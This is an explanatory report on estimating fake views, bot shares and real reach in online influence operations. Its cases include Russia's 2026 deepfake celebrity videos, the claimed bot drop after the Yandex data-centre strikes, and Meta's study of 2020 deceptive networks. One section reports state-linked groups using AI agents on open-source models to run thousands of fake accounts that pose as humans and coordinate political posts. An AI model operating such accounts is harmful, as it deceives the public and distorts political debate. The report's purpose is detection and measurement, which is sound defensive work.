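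Fake views cost much less than advertising. The team calculated that one euro would buy 15,600 fake views on X, compared with roughly 1,600 views through the advertisements. Fake views on X had become cheaper since 2024, while other kinds of fake engagement there had become more expensive. The following autumn, a Russian network's posts on X were getting very high view counts but almost no other engagement.

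### The celebrity videos of autumn 2026

The network was Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload, which had also produced the USAID clip. On 11 and 12 September 2026 it posted videos on X in which American film and television stars seemed to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles and ask people not to vote for them in the November midterm elections. According to The Insider, the operators used footage of stars including Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd and Sarah Jessica Parker. The clips displayed CNN's logo and the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and each ended with a request to share it.

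More videos followed on 18 September, this time with the New York Times logo. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced three of them to Cameo, a website where celebrities sell personal video messages. The footage of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin was genuine, but somebody had replaced the sound and added captions. A voice resembling Harris's described her work on a Netflix project called "The Party of Sodom", which Lead Stories could not find in a large film database.

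Bloomberg reported in mid-October that the view counts were fake too. According to Meduza's summary of that investigation, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the posts showed tens to hundreds of thousands of views. Some clips gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour, and then the count stopped. They received almost no likes or reposts.

Estimates of the real audience are far lower than the view counts. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage, credits Mother Jones with an estimate that one such post had probably reached only a few thousand X users. The figure is rough and second-hand, but still useful. If 3,000 people each saw the post twice, they would account for 6,000 of its 200,000 views, or 3 per cent. Even if the true audience were five times as large,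 85 per cent of the views would be fake.

The attribution to Matryoshka is less certain for some of the videos than for others. Antibot4Navalny, which tracks pro-Russian bots, gave The Insider links that tied the first September posts to the network's accounts. AFP's fact-checkers wrote more cautiously that the videos "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka, according to The Stochastic Parrot, whereas Bloomberg stated it as fact. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, later said that a classified intelligence report described a Russian campaign against candidates in the midterms. Their statement strengthens the case for Russian involvement, but it isn't evidence that the videos reached more people.

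Two years earlier, the same operation's counts had looked different. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) examined its videos about supposed fraud in that year's presidential election, none of which had yet passed 7,000 views. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. Others had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all from a bot network whose accounts also promoted cryptocurrency. The suspicious posts in 2024 had too many likes for the number of replies, whereas those in 2026 had too many views for the number of likes. An analyst who checked only for surplus likes, based on the 2024 posts, would therefore not have flagged the 2026 posts. The fall in the price of views on X may explain the change, but nobody has shown that it does.

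Some of the large counts from that autumn may be real. On 20 October, videos appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, of sexual assault, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a different Russian operation from Matryoshka. Meduza reports inflated counts only for Matryoshka's posts, so the 1.3 million views need a separate investigation before anyone accepts or dismisses them.

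### Whether fake popularity attracts real people

Besides distorting the counts, fake views could help an operator if a platform's ranking system treated them as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people, or if people paid more attention to the post because it looked popular.

Ranking systems differ in how much weight they give to views. Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. That code scored each post by predicting what a particular user would do with it. A predicted reply counted for 27 times as much as a predicted like, while a prediction that the user would watch half of a video counted for a hundredth as much as a predicted like. X has since replaced that system, but if the new one uses similar weights, 200,000 fake views with hardly any likes or replies would do little to spread a post. The flat counts of autumn 2026 are consistent with this. If the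 bots' views had led X to recommend the clips widely, the totals should have kept rising after the bots finished. The flat counts don't prove it, however, because X may also have restricted the posts.

Fake activity has been more effective on lists of popular topics. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2021), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues described groups of accounts that pushed a phrase onto Twitter's list of trends by posting it at the same time and then deleting the posts almost immediately. They found more than 19,000 fake trends, which made up at least a fifth of the top ten global trends. Twitter's ranking kept counting the deleted posts as interest, much as VKontakte's counters kept the likes of deleted accounts. The study shows that the phrases reached the list, but not how many additional people read about them there.

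The best-known evidence on people's own behaviour comes from Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a news website where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to start with one fake upvote (about 4,000 comments), one fake downvote (about 1,900) or no added vote (the rest). The site did not sort comments by score, so any difference between the groups had to come from the readers rather than placement.

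Muchnik and colleagues found that the first reader to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it too. By the end, these comments had scores 25 per cent higher on average than untouched ones. That was a difference of less than one point, because readers cast only about three votes per comment (308,515 in total). Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them. The herding was clear for politics, business, and culture and society, but there was no significant herding for economics or general news.

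Glenski and Weninger tested the same idea on Reddit, where votes also help decide how prominently a post appears. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017), they reported that a single random upvote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average and made it about 25 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Upvotes had no such effect on comments, but downvotes lowered comment scores by 37 per cent, so Reddit readers did not correct unfair criticism as readers on the first website had tended to do.

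*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested a much larger deception on a music website set up for the study, with 12,207 participants and 48 songs by unknown bands. After real download counts had accumulated, the researchers reversed them for some participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false rank as people downloaded what others had supposedly chosen. But the very best songs recovered over time, and people who saw the reversed counts downloaded less music overall, perhaps because they tried the apparent hits, did not like them and lost interest.

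More fake popularity does not seem to bring proportionately more real popularity. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave people on several websites arbitrary early successes, including donations to fundraising projects and signatures on petitions. Recipients did better afterwards than a control group, but larger gifts helped little more than small ones. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the 25 per cent effect of a single fake vote by 200,000 fake views. A view is also a weaker signal than a vote, since a person scrolling past a post may never look at the counter.

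None of these experiments inflated the view count of a political video and then counted the extra people who watched it. They make some effect plausible, though probably a modest one, and more likely for fake likes, votes or comments than for views alone. Search data may help fill part of the gap. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two Clemson University researchers who followed Storm-1516's invented stories about Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. A purchased view on X does not produce a Google search, so a rise in searches is better evidence of real curiosity. But it would take a further comparison to tell whether the fake engagement attracted those people or a famous account or news report did.

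### What is left after subtraction

If fake views can attract real ones, the displayed count has three parts:

displayed views = fake views + real views the post would have had anyway + real views gained because of the fake ones.

If a hypothetical post displays 200,000 views and 195,000 are fake, the remaining 5,000 real views are the right starting point for estimating how many people saw it. That number doesn't show how many real views the post would have had without bots. If the bots had increased its real audience by a quarter (a figure borrowed from the voting experiment only for illustration), the post would have had 4,000 real views without them, and the purchased bots would account for the other 1,000.

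An analyst assessing exposure should count those 1,000 views because real people produced them, but one assessing the content's appeal should exclude them. The post's view count doesn't separate them from other views, so the analyst has to estimate them by comparing the post with similar posts that received no fake views. Ideally, the posts left without fake views would be chosen at random, but an operator is unlikely to do that. The closest substitute is posts from the same network that the bots didn't boost, though the operator may have chosen to boost the more promising ones.

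Subtracting fake views also gives the wrong result if YouTube or X has already removed some of them from the total. An analyst who then deducts the full number will underestimate the real audience, and may even get a negative figure. The estimate of fake views and the displayed count therefore have to refer to the same moment.

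## Estimating how much of a count is fake

An analyst who did not buy the bots has to estimate the bots' share of a count from indirect signs. Advertisers have long dealt with this problem because they often pay by the impression and lose money whenever a program, rather than a person, loads an ad. They use the term "invalid traffic" for views and clicks that should not be counted.

### How advertisers filter out bots

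The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body that sets standards for audience measurement, divides invalid traffic into two classes. Routine checks, mainly against lists, can catch general invalid traffic. Sophisticated invalid traffic resembles human activity closely enough that finding it takes deeper analysis, evidence from several sources and often human judgement.

Much general invalid traffic comes from programs that do not hide what they are. A search engine's crawler, for example, identifies itself as a bot in its user agent, a short label it sends to each website. AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, a trade-press report, mentions two lists that the industry uses to recognise such traffic. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body, publishes a list of known bots, and TAG, an anti-fraud group, keeps a list of data-centre internet addresses. Few people browse the web from a data centre, so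 a view from one is probably automated.

A bot on somebody's infected home computer can pass both checks, so companies also test behaviour. They look for clicks at perfectly regular intervals, a cursor that never moves, a supposed phone with a desktop computer's screen, or one address that loads hundreds of pages an hour. No single sign is conclusive, so analysts combine many. Firms that want the MRC's accreditation must let independent auditors examine their methods. Accreditation means that a firm follows an accepted procedure, but an advertiser cannot use it to work out how many bots got through in a particular campaign.

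Adalytics, a firm that analyses where brands' advertisements appear, reported in March 2025 that advertising companies had been showing advertisements to bots in data centres since at least 2020. The advertisers included the US Navy, the Census Bureau and the New York police. Many of the advertisements appeared to use paid filters meant to stop advertisers from bidding to reach bots. Some of the Navy's advertisements were shown to bots in Google's cloud that were openly labelled as bots, although the advertisements' code referred to a charge for bot avoidance by DoubleVerify, one of the largest filtering companies. AdExchanger put the findings to people in the industry, most of whom asked for anonymity, and all agreed that these bots were among the easiest to spot.

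Before the study appeared, DoubleVerify's *Setting the Record Straight* (January 2025) accused Adalytics of misunderstanding the MRC's rules. DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* then called the published study inaccurate and misleading. The company's main argument is that blocking a bot before the bid differs from detecting it, which can also happen after the advertisement has run. DoubleVerify added that Adalytics was promoting its own services and had no industry-backed test of its accuracy. An opinion writer for MediaPost thought everyone might technically be right, since the bots did receive the advertisements and the advertisers got a discount later.

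Nobody disputes that some openly declared bots got past the filters when the advertisements ran, and for influence operations this matters more than the argument over billing. These cases show that an analyst should not assume a count is free of bots just because it has passed through a commercial filter. They do not give the filters' error rate, which would also require a count of the bots the filters stopped.

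### Tests that carry over to social media

A bot on X or TikTok usually signs in as an ordinary user and does not identify itself as a bot, so lists of known crawlers are little help. Behavioural tests are more useful here, and platforms can run all of them in more detail than outsiders can.

| Test | What an outsider can use | What the platform can add | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
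| Timing of views | The public total, recorded every few minutes | The time and origin of every view | A news report or a celebrity's repost |
| Ratio of views to likes and comments | Public counts for similar posts | Watching time, and ratios for each part of the audience | A different topic, format or counting rule |
| Links between accounts | Creation dates, reused photos, shared followers | Internet addresses, devices, log-in patterns | Colleagues or family members who share a connection |
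| Coordinated sharing | Identical links or texts posted together, on several platforms | Deleted posts and private actions on its own platform | Fans and party activists who organise openly |

Outsiders can apply only two of the tests in the table to views, timing and ratios, because platforms don't publish who watched. The timing test also requires someone to have recorded the count as it rose. The view counts of the celebrity videos of autumn 2026 shot up within an hour and then stopped, but they look much less suspicious to someone who sees only the final number.

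The ratio of likes to views can give a rough estimate of how many views are real. Suppose a network's ordinary posts get one like for every 100 views, and one post shows 200,000 views and 60 likes. At the usual rate, 60 likes correspond to 6,000 real views, so about 97 per cent of the total would be fake. If ordinary posts vary between one like per 50 views and one per 300, the estimate ranges from 3,000 to 18,000 real views. The method fails when the operator has also bought likes. The comparison posts should come from the same platform and period, because YouTube's change to how it counts views in August 2026 would by itself have lowered the ratio.

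Tests for coordinated sharing work on accounts that repost or comment in public. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses data from one such test on Twitter. Earlier researchers had compared the behaviour of the most influential users in a debate, pair by pair, and grouped the most similar pairs into clusters. The version used here kept the top one per cent of similarity scores. Such a threshold will always flag some accounts, even in a debate without an organised campaign. Di Marco and colleagues therefore call the accounts coordinated but do not claim that they are fake.

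*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes how platforms and outside researchers used to combine their evidence. Twitter had IP addresses, logins and device data, which might show that a network operated from China but often not who ran it. Outside researchers could follow the same operation on other sites and check whether anybody had paid attention. In 2022 Twitter gave them the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) had no likes.

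European researchers can apply for such data under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026) explains that the Act gives researchers access to large platforms' public data and, under certain conditions, their internal data. The procedures are for specific research projects and often take a long time, and platforms frequently refuse applications. An investigator who needs an answer this week will generally have to rely on public counts.

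### Measuring a detector's mistakes

A detector, whether a program or an analyst with a checklist, will miss some fake accounts and wrongly flag some real ones. Its sensitivity is the share of fake accounts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of real accounts that it leaves unflagged.

To measure sensitivity, researchers need accounts they know are fake, which they can get by buying engagement. If they order 500 likes for a post that nobody else is likely to find, they can treat practically every account that responds as fake. They mix those accounts with others, run the detector and see how many of the 500 it flags. The NATO centre's purchases give a rough idea of how much sensitivity may vary, since TikTok removed hardly any of the fake accounts and VKontakte removed nearly all. Removal is an imperfect measure of detection, because a platform may recognise a fake account and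 leave it up.

Accounts that a platform has exposed, such as those Twitter released in 2022, are another source of known fakes. But they include only the accounts the platform caught, so a detector may do well on them and still miss the ones the platform missed. Bought accounts avoid this problem, although cheap spam bots may be easier to recognise than accounts run by a careful state agency.

Measuring specificity requires accounts that certainly belong to real people. One dataset that Di Marco and colleagues use pairs each exposed state operation with a control group of users who posted with the same hashtags in the same period and had no known link to the operation. This is a sensible comparison, but some of the controls may be undetected fakes. Survey volunteers who disclose their account names would be safer. The sample should include people who post about politics a hundred times a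 day, since a detector is most likely to mistake them for bots.

### Correcting the flagged share

The share of accounts that a detector flags is not the share that are fake. The flagged accounts consist of the fakes it caught and the real people it accused by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × fake share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fake share)

Solving this for the fake share gives the correction:

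true fake share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent flags 35 per cent of the accounts that commented on a video. The share that is actually fake is (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40 per cent. If 400 of 1,000 commenters are fake, the detector flags 320 of them and 30 of the 600 real people, a total of 350, which matches the 35 per cent flagged.

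Now suppose the operator uses AI to write the comments, which cuts the detector's sensitivity to 50 per cent. If it still flags 35 per cent of the accounts, the calculation becomes 0.30 / 0.45, and the fake share is 67 per cent. An analyst who did not know that sensitivity had fallen would report that most of the commenters were real.

The table gives the true fake share for a flagged share of 35 per cent.

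| Sensitivity | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 40% | 43% |
| 65% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 63% | 67% | 69% |

Sensitivity matters more than specificity in this example, but the reverse is true when fake accounts are rare. If the detector with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity flags only 8 per cent of commenters, the corrected fake share is 4 per cent, and 48 of every 80 flagged accounts belong to real people. If it flags fewer than 5 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, which means that the specificity is higher than the analyst assumed or the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

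An analyst who knows the specificity but not the sensitivity can still set a lower limit on the fake share. If 35 per cent of accounts are flagged and specificity is 95 per cent, at least 32 per cent are fake, which is the share if the detector catches every fake. There is no useful upper limit, because a sensitivity of 35 per cent would mean that every account was fake. A report should therefore give a range, together with the error rates behind it. If sensitivity could lie anywhere between 50 and 80 per cent and specificity between 90 and 99, the report should say that between 36 and 69 per cent of the commenting accounts were fake, rather than give a single figure such as 40 per cent.

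The result applies only to what the detector examined. If 40 per cent of commenters are fake, they may have written more than 40 per cent of the comments, because one bot can comment many times. The fake accounts' share of the views could be very different, as it probably was in the NATO centre's advertising test.

### Accounts run by AI

Several reports from 2026 suggest that a fall in sensitivity is a realistic worry. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation from September, groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. Agents are AI systems that can operate software and complete tasks without constant instructions. They opened the accounts, filled them with political material and coordinated their posts. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the newspaper that agents could look more like human users.

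US officials said the groups had used Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. This removes a useful source of evidence, because AI companies cannot read the prompts when a model runs on the operator's own computer.

The number of accounts can still mislead. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run accounts that argued both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, and that their comments did little to boost engagement. Sellek described the project as defensive research and denied running influence campaigns, so he had a reason to play down the results. If his figures are right, counting the accounts IntelEye bought would overstate the operation's working size about tenfold.

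Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, which found a similar change. Older spam bots posted in bulk, while newer accounts join existing conversations with AI-generated text and pictures. The NATO team recommends examining whole conversations, the timing of posts and the relationships between accounts. An agent can easily vary the comments it writes for each account, but hiding that the same forty accounts always comment on one politician's posts is harder.

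In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) took a similar approach to AI-written text, inserting messages written by OpenAI's GPT into real streams of posts and testing several detectors on them. A detector based on RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, worked best. Grimme then combined its results for individual messages across users, periods and topics, and recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

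Combining a detector's results across an account's messages gives stronger evidence than a single result. If a detector wrongly flags one human message in twenty, an account with one flagged message may well belong to a person. An account with fifteen of twenty messages flagged almost certainly uses AI, provided the detector's errors are independent. They may not be, since a detector could repeatedly flag one person's messages because of their formal style.

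The method detected growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. These amounts don't show what share of the posts is fake, because real people also use chatbots to write or translate their posts. The artificial campaigns are a known sample for testing the method, but the results apply only to the model that wrote the campaigns. Posts from a newer or modified model may be harder to detect.

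Researchers could create the missing test sample by registering accounts automatically, letting AI agents run them on harmless subjects, and counting how many a detector finds. They would have to repeat the test whenever operators adopted better models. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that registered accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. TikTok and YouTube did not require a CAPTCHA, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately.

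### How much of the spread coordinated accounts cause

Some real people share a post only because coordinated accounts shared it first. Di Marco and colleagues try to measure this effect by following how a post passes from one user to the next, in a chain of shares they call a cascade.

Di Marco and colleagues mainly used data from 49,331 cascades on Twitter during the month before the British general election of December 2019. Twitter's data recorded every retweet as if it came directly from the original author, so earlier researchers had to reconstruct the routes. They assumed that each user had retweeted from the account they followed that had most recently shared the post. In each cascade, Di Marco and colleagues counted the users outside the coordinated group who had retweeted directly from someone inside it. They compared that count with the highest count the same number of coordinated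 accounts could have reached from the best possible positions.

In a hypothetical cascade of 105 users, five accounts are coordinated, and 12 of the other 100 users retweet directly from them. If the best positions in the cascade would have produced 60 such retweets, the coordinated accounts achieved 20 per cent of their potential, but only 12 per cent of the other users retweeted directly from them. To work out how much of the cascade the operation caused, an analyst needs the 12 per cent, plus an estimate of the people further down the chain. Some of the 12 might have come across the post anyway.

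The coordinated accounts had little influence in the British cascades, but Di Marco and colleagues got different results for networks from state-backed operations that the platform had identified and removed. They selected 19 networks, in which the oper’s own accounts made up anywhere from 7 of 10,141 users to about half of all users. The original cascades were not available, so they simulated how a message would spread. Each account that received the message had one chance to pass it on to each neighbour, with the same probability everywhere. They ran the simulation from the operation's accounts, then from the same number of random accounts, and then from the same number of accounts at the centre of the network.

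In simulations of several campaigns, the operation's accounts spread the message at least as far as the central accounts did. The accounts were therefore well placed to spread content, but they may not have actually spread it that far, because people are more likely to pass on some messages than others. A clumsy forgery may stop after one step. The team also reconstructed cascades from these networks and got results consistent with the simulations. Together, the two datasets suggest that no single percentage would describe the influence of coordinated accounts in every campaign.

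### The Yandex outages of October 2026

An outage could in principle show how much of a conversation is fake without any detector. If all of an operation's accounts ran from one building and it lost power, the percentage drop in posts would equal those accounts' share of the conversation. Many people believed they had seen this happen in October 2026.

Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian search and technology company, at Sasovo on 8 October, in the Kaluga region on 9 October and at Vladimir on 11 October. Posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent among supporters of Donald Trump, the far-right German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Zelenskyy told a conference in Warsaw on 12 October that it had become "a little easier to breathe on many social media platforms" because there were fewer bots (Allnutt, *Zelenskyy Says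 Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*, 2026).

The most common evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing bot traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. The fall was real, but these "bots" were mostly the crawlers that index web pages for Yandex's search engine. According to *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, an analysis by Graphika, a company that maps online communities, one version of the chart carried Reform UK's logo and had 674,000 views, although it contained no data about the party. Six of the most widely shared posts making such claims had a total of 6.3 million views.

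A second chart, which showed daily activity around the AfD falling by 30 per cent and then 56 per cent, was fabricated. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted it on 11 October, commenting that it would be telling if confirmed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day. Lead Stories pointed out that the line continued to 15 October, four days after the chart appeared, and included a recovery that could not yet have happened. A Threads user who had shared the chart apologised and said it was AI-generated.

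Graphika found no notable decline in the communities named in the posts, and the most active accounts were still posting. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, compared with 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. This was a fall of 4 per cent, although the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent in the previous 11 weeks.

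Other monitors mostly agreed. *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* (Fornusek, 2026) reports that NASK, a Polish state research institute, saw no significant decrease in activity by disinformation accounts between 30 September and 11 October. Roman Osadchuk of LetsData, a disinformation-monitoring company, saw a moderate dip over the weekend among both real users and bots, but considered it a coincidence. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that LetsData also found that Russia-linked networks had kept to their usual weekly pattern.

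The best evidence on the other side comes from the Centre for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian state body, which studied suspicious Facebook and Telegram accounts that posted about 26 topics. The Ukrainian site Texty summarised its findings in *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*. Messages fell by 83.6 per cent on 8 October and by 42.6 per cent on 12 October, after strikes completely shut down Yandex data centres at Sasovo and Vladimir. They did not fall sharply after the strike in Kaluga, which caused only partial damage. On 10 and 11 October the total was already higher than on the day before the first strike.

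These findings don't contradict Graphika's, because Graphika studied Western communities and saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking ones. A drop of 83.6 per cent is hard to dismiss as ordinary variation, but the data cover only seven days, two of them before the first strike, so they can't show how often such drops happen without a strike. A later study by the group CAT-UA, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026), only partly supports the Ukrainian centre's result. It reported that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of five topics on 8 and 11 October, which matches the centre's date for the first drop but not the second.

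A sound test would use evidence gathered before the outage to list accounts that depended on the damaged site, then count posts from that fixed list. Counting all posts that contain a political phrase would mix the bots with everyone else who uses it. According to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026), users pointed to a drop in posts on X with phrases such as "Free Palestine", but some of the graphs covered an unfinished day. The analyst should count posts over complete days and compare each day with the same weekday over at least two or three months.

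The test also needs comparison accounts that discuss the same subjects but do not depend on the data centre. If posts from the suspected accounts fall by 30 per cent on a Sunday and those from the comparison accounts fall by 20 per cent, the outage can explain only about 10 points of the drop. Hourly data would help, since accounts that depend on the data centre should stop when it fails and resume when it recovers. However, an operation that can move to another host within hours might show only a brief dip. 24 Канал's *На людей плювати* (2026) reported that Cloudflare had seen Russian bot traffic shift quickly to other hosts, although that observation, like the original chart, concerns web traffic and does not identify social media accounts.

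Finally, the expected drop has to be large enough to notice. If bots had written a tenth of the posts in the AfD communities and all of them had stopped, the total would have fallen by 10 per cent, which is well within the normal range for a Sunday. Graphika's check on the most active accounts makes a mass disappearance very unlikely, but a small group of bots could have gone silent without changing its figures much.

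## Turning views into people reached

Once an analyst has removed fake activity from a view count, the remaining views come from people, but one person may account for many of them. In a press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission blamed Meta for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including some with AI-generated versions of public figures. The advertisements had "billions of impressions" in the EU, which has about 450 million inhabitants, so most of the impressions must be repeats. The press release doesn't give the number of people reached, and two billion impressions could mean 400 million people who saw five advertisements each or 40 million who saw fifty.

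Reach equals views divided by frequency, and outsiders can usually see the views but not the frequency. They also can't get a campaign's reach by adding up the reach of its posts, because the audiences overlap. Suppose three posts reach 400,000, 300,000 and 200,000 people in a country with a million users. The campaign's total reach is at least 400,000, if everyone who saw the smaller posts also saw the largest, and at most 900,000, if nobody saw more than one. If the three audiences were random samples of the million users, 336,000 people would miss all three posts (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 of the total) and 664,000 would see at least one. Real audiences are seldom random. People who follow an account tend to see several of its posts, so the true figure is often lower. Adding up daily reach over a month, or reach on several platforms, has the same problem.

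### Forty-nine networks in the 2020 election

Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, could count viewers directly because they worked with Meta and used its internal records. They studied 49 of what they call deceptive online networks, groups that coordinate their activity and mislead people about who is behind it. Meta had identified these networks as targeting Americans between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021. It had removed 13 for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, usually with a political aim. The other 36 posted about American politics to make money, mostly by drawing people to websites where the operators could profit from clicks. For Facebook, the team counted a view whenever a post was on screen for more than a quarter of a second.

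The networks reached about 37 million Facebook users (15 per cent of US adults active on the platform) and 3 million Instagram users (2 per cent). The two totals can't be added to make 40 million people, because anyone who saw the content on both platforms would be counted twice.

Even the Facebook total may overstate the number of people reached, because a platform's "unique users" can include several accounts belonging to one person. The team counted about 250 million adult users who were active on at least one day, roughly the entire American voting-age population. But when the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in early 2021, only 69 per cent said they used Facebook. Second accounts probably explain part of the difference, and people who rarely log in may explain some of the rest. If duplicates explained the whole difference and were as likely as other accounts to see the networks'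 posts, 37 million users would be roughly 26 million people.

Three networks accounted for over 70 per cent of the users reached across both platforms, and nearly 80 per cent of those on Facebook. The largest was Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, which ran fake profiles of US citizens and reached 13.4 million users. A group from Kosovo that had taken over a comedy page reached 10.5 million, and another profit-seeking network reached 9.7 million. These figures add up to 91 per cent of everyone reached on Facebook, rather than nearly 80 per cent, because people who saw more than one of the three networks are counted more than once.

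Most of the other networks had far smaller audiences, and eight reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook. The five Russian networks that Meta removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour together reached fewer than 55,000 users on the two platforms, although earlier researchers had concentrated on Russian campaigns.

The largest networks reached most of their audience through reshares. Rally Forge's posts reached 1.3 million people from its own accounts and 13 million through reshares by accounts outside the network (some people saw them both ways). The third-largest network reached under half a million users directly and 9.4 million through reshares. On Facebook, about two million people, or 5.67 per cent of those who saw any network's content, reshared it, and they produced most of the audience.

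A share count is therefore some evidence of reach, but a poor guide to what the sharers believed. However, the finding depends on Meta's judgement of which accounts belonged to a network. Meta gave the academics little explanation of how it decided, and any fake account it missed would be counted as unaffiliated. Still, unaffiliated accounts reshared Rally Forge's posts millions of times, so Meta would have had to miss many fakes to reverse the result.

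Networks could also reach large audiences without relying on reshares. One profit-seeking network reached 2.2 million Facebook users, mostly directly, and Rally Forge spent about $1.15 million on Facebook advertisements. The team also looked at earlier experiments in which Facebook had given some volunteers a feed without reshares and others a chronological feed. Both groups saw less of the networks' content, but they also used Facebook less, and too few participants had seen the content to separate the effect of the feed change from the effect of using Facebook less.

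The study also lets us test the assumption that audiences overlap at random. On Facebook, 15.3 million people saw posts from the political networks, 27.7 million saw posts from the profit-seeking ones, and 36.8 million saw posts from at least one of the two kinds. About 6.2 million people therefore saw both, compared with the 1.7 million or so we would expect if the audiences were independent. The two kinds of network reached similar users, so a formula that assumes random overlap would have overestimated their combined reach by about 12 per cent.

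### When the ranking reverses

The political networks had more views on Instagram than on Facebook but reached far fewer people there.

| Networks and platform | Views | Users reached | Views per user reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 55.9 million | 15.3 million | 3.7 |
| Political, Instagram | 69.3 million | 2.9 million | 23.6 |
| Profit-seeking, Facebook | 119.4 million | 27.7 million | 4.3 |
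| Profit-seeking, Instagram | 0.36 million | 0.03 million | 10.3 |

The political networks got 24 per cent more views on Instagram than on Facebook, but they reached five times as many users on Facebook. One network, linked to Mexico and Venezuela, accounted for 95 per cent of the Instagram users reached.

The Instagram figures leave out reshares and start three weeks later than the Facebook figures, because of a gap in the data. Complete figures could only increase Instagram's lead in views. They are very unlikely to change the order by reach, because they would have to add more than 12 million people.

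Which ranking matters depends on the claim. If seeing a false voting date once is enough to mislead someone, the number of people reached is the better measure. If a message works only through repetition, 2.9 million people who each saw about 24 posts could matter more than 15.3 million who saw three or four. A report should give both reach and frequency so that readers can judge.

Frequency is an average, and very few people may have seen close to that many posts. Appel and colleagues found that one per cent of Instagram's active users, about 1.6 million people, accounted for 96 per cent of all views of the networks' posts. These users saw about 42 posts each, while the remaining 1.4 million viewers saw about two. On Facebook, the most exposed one per cent (2.5 million people) accounted for 55 per cent of the views and saw about 38 posts each. The other 34 million viewers averaged 2.3, so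 Facebook's overall average of 4.8 views per person is about twice what a typical viewer saw.

The heaviest viewers on the two platforms thus saw similar numbers of posts. Facebook's average frequency was lower because its networks also reached tens of millions of people who saw only a few posts, mostly through reshares. A high average can be a sign that a campaign has failed to spread beyond its regular audience.

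Borrowing a frequency from another campaign is risky for the same reason. NewsGuard counted 55.8 million views for five Storm-1516 stories about France. Dividing by Facebook's average of 4.8 views per person gives 11.7 million people, while dividing by Instagram's 23.4 gives 2.4 million. Neither average comes from X, although NewsGuard's figures include thousands of X posts, and neither calculation removes the fake views. The two audience estimates differ almost fivefold, but giving that range may still be more useful than reporting 55.8 million views as if they were people.

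### How much of what people saw

People who saw a network's posts also saw a lot of other political content. Among study participants who encountered any of the networks in the 41 days before the election, the networks' posts made up an average of 0.3 per cent of the political content they viewed on Facebook. At the 99th percentile, the share was 3 per cent. Less than a tenth of what Facebook users saw was political, so the networks' posts were an even smaller share of everything they saw.

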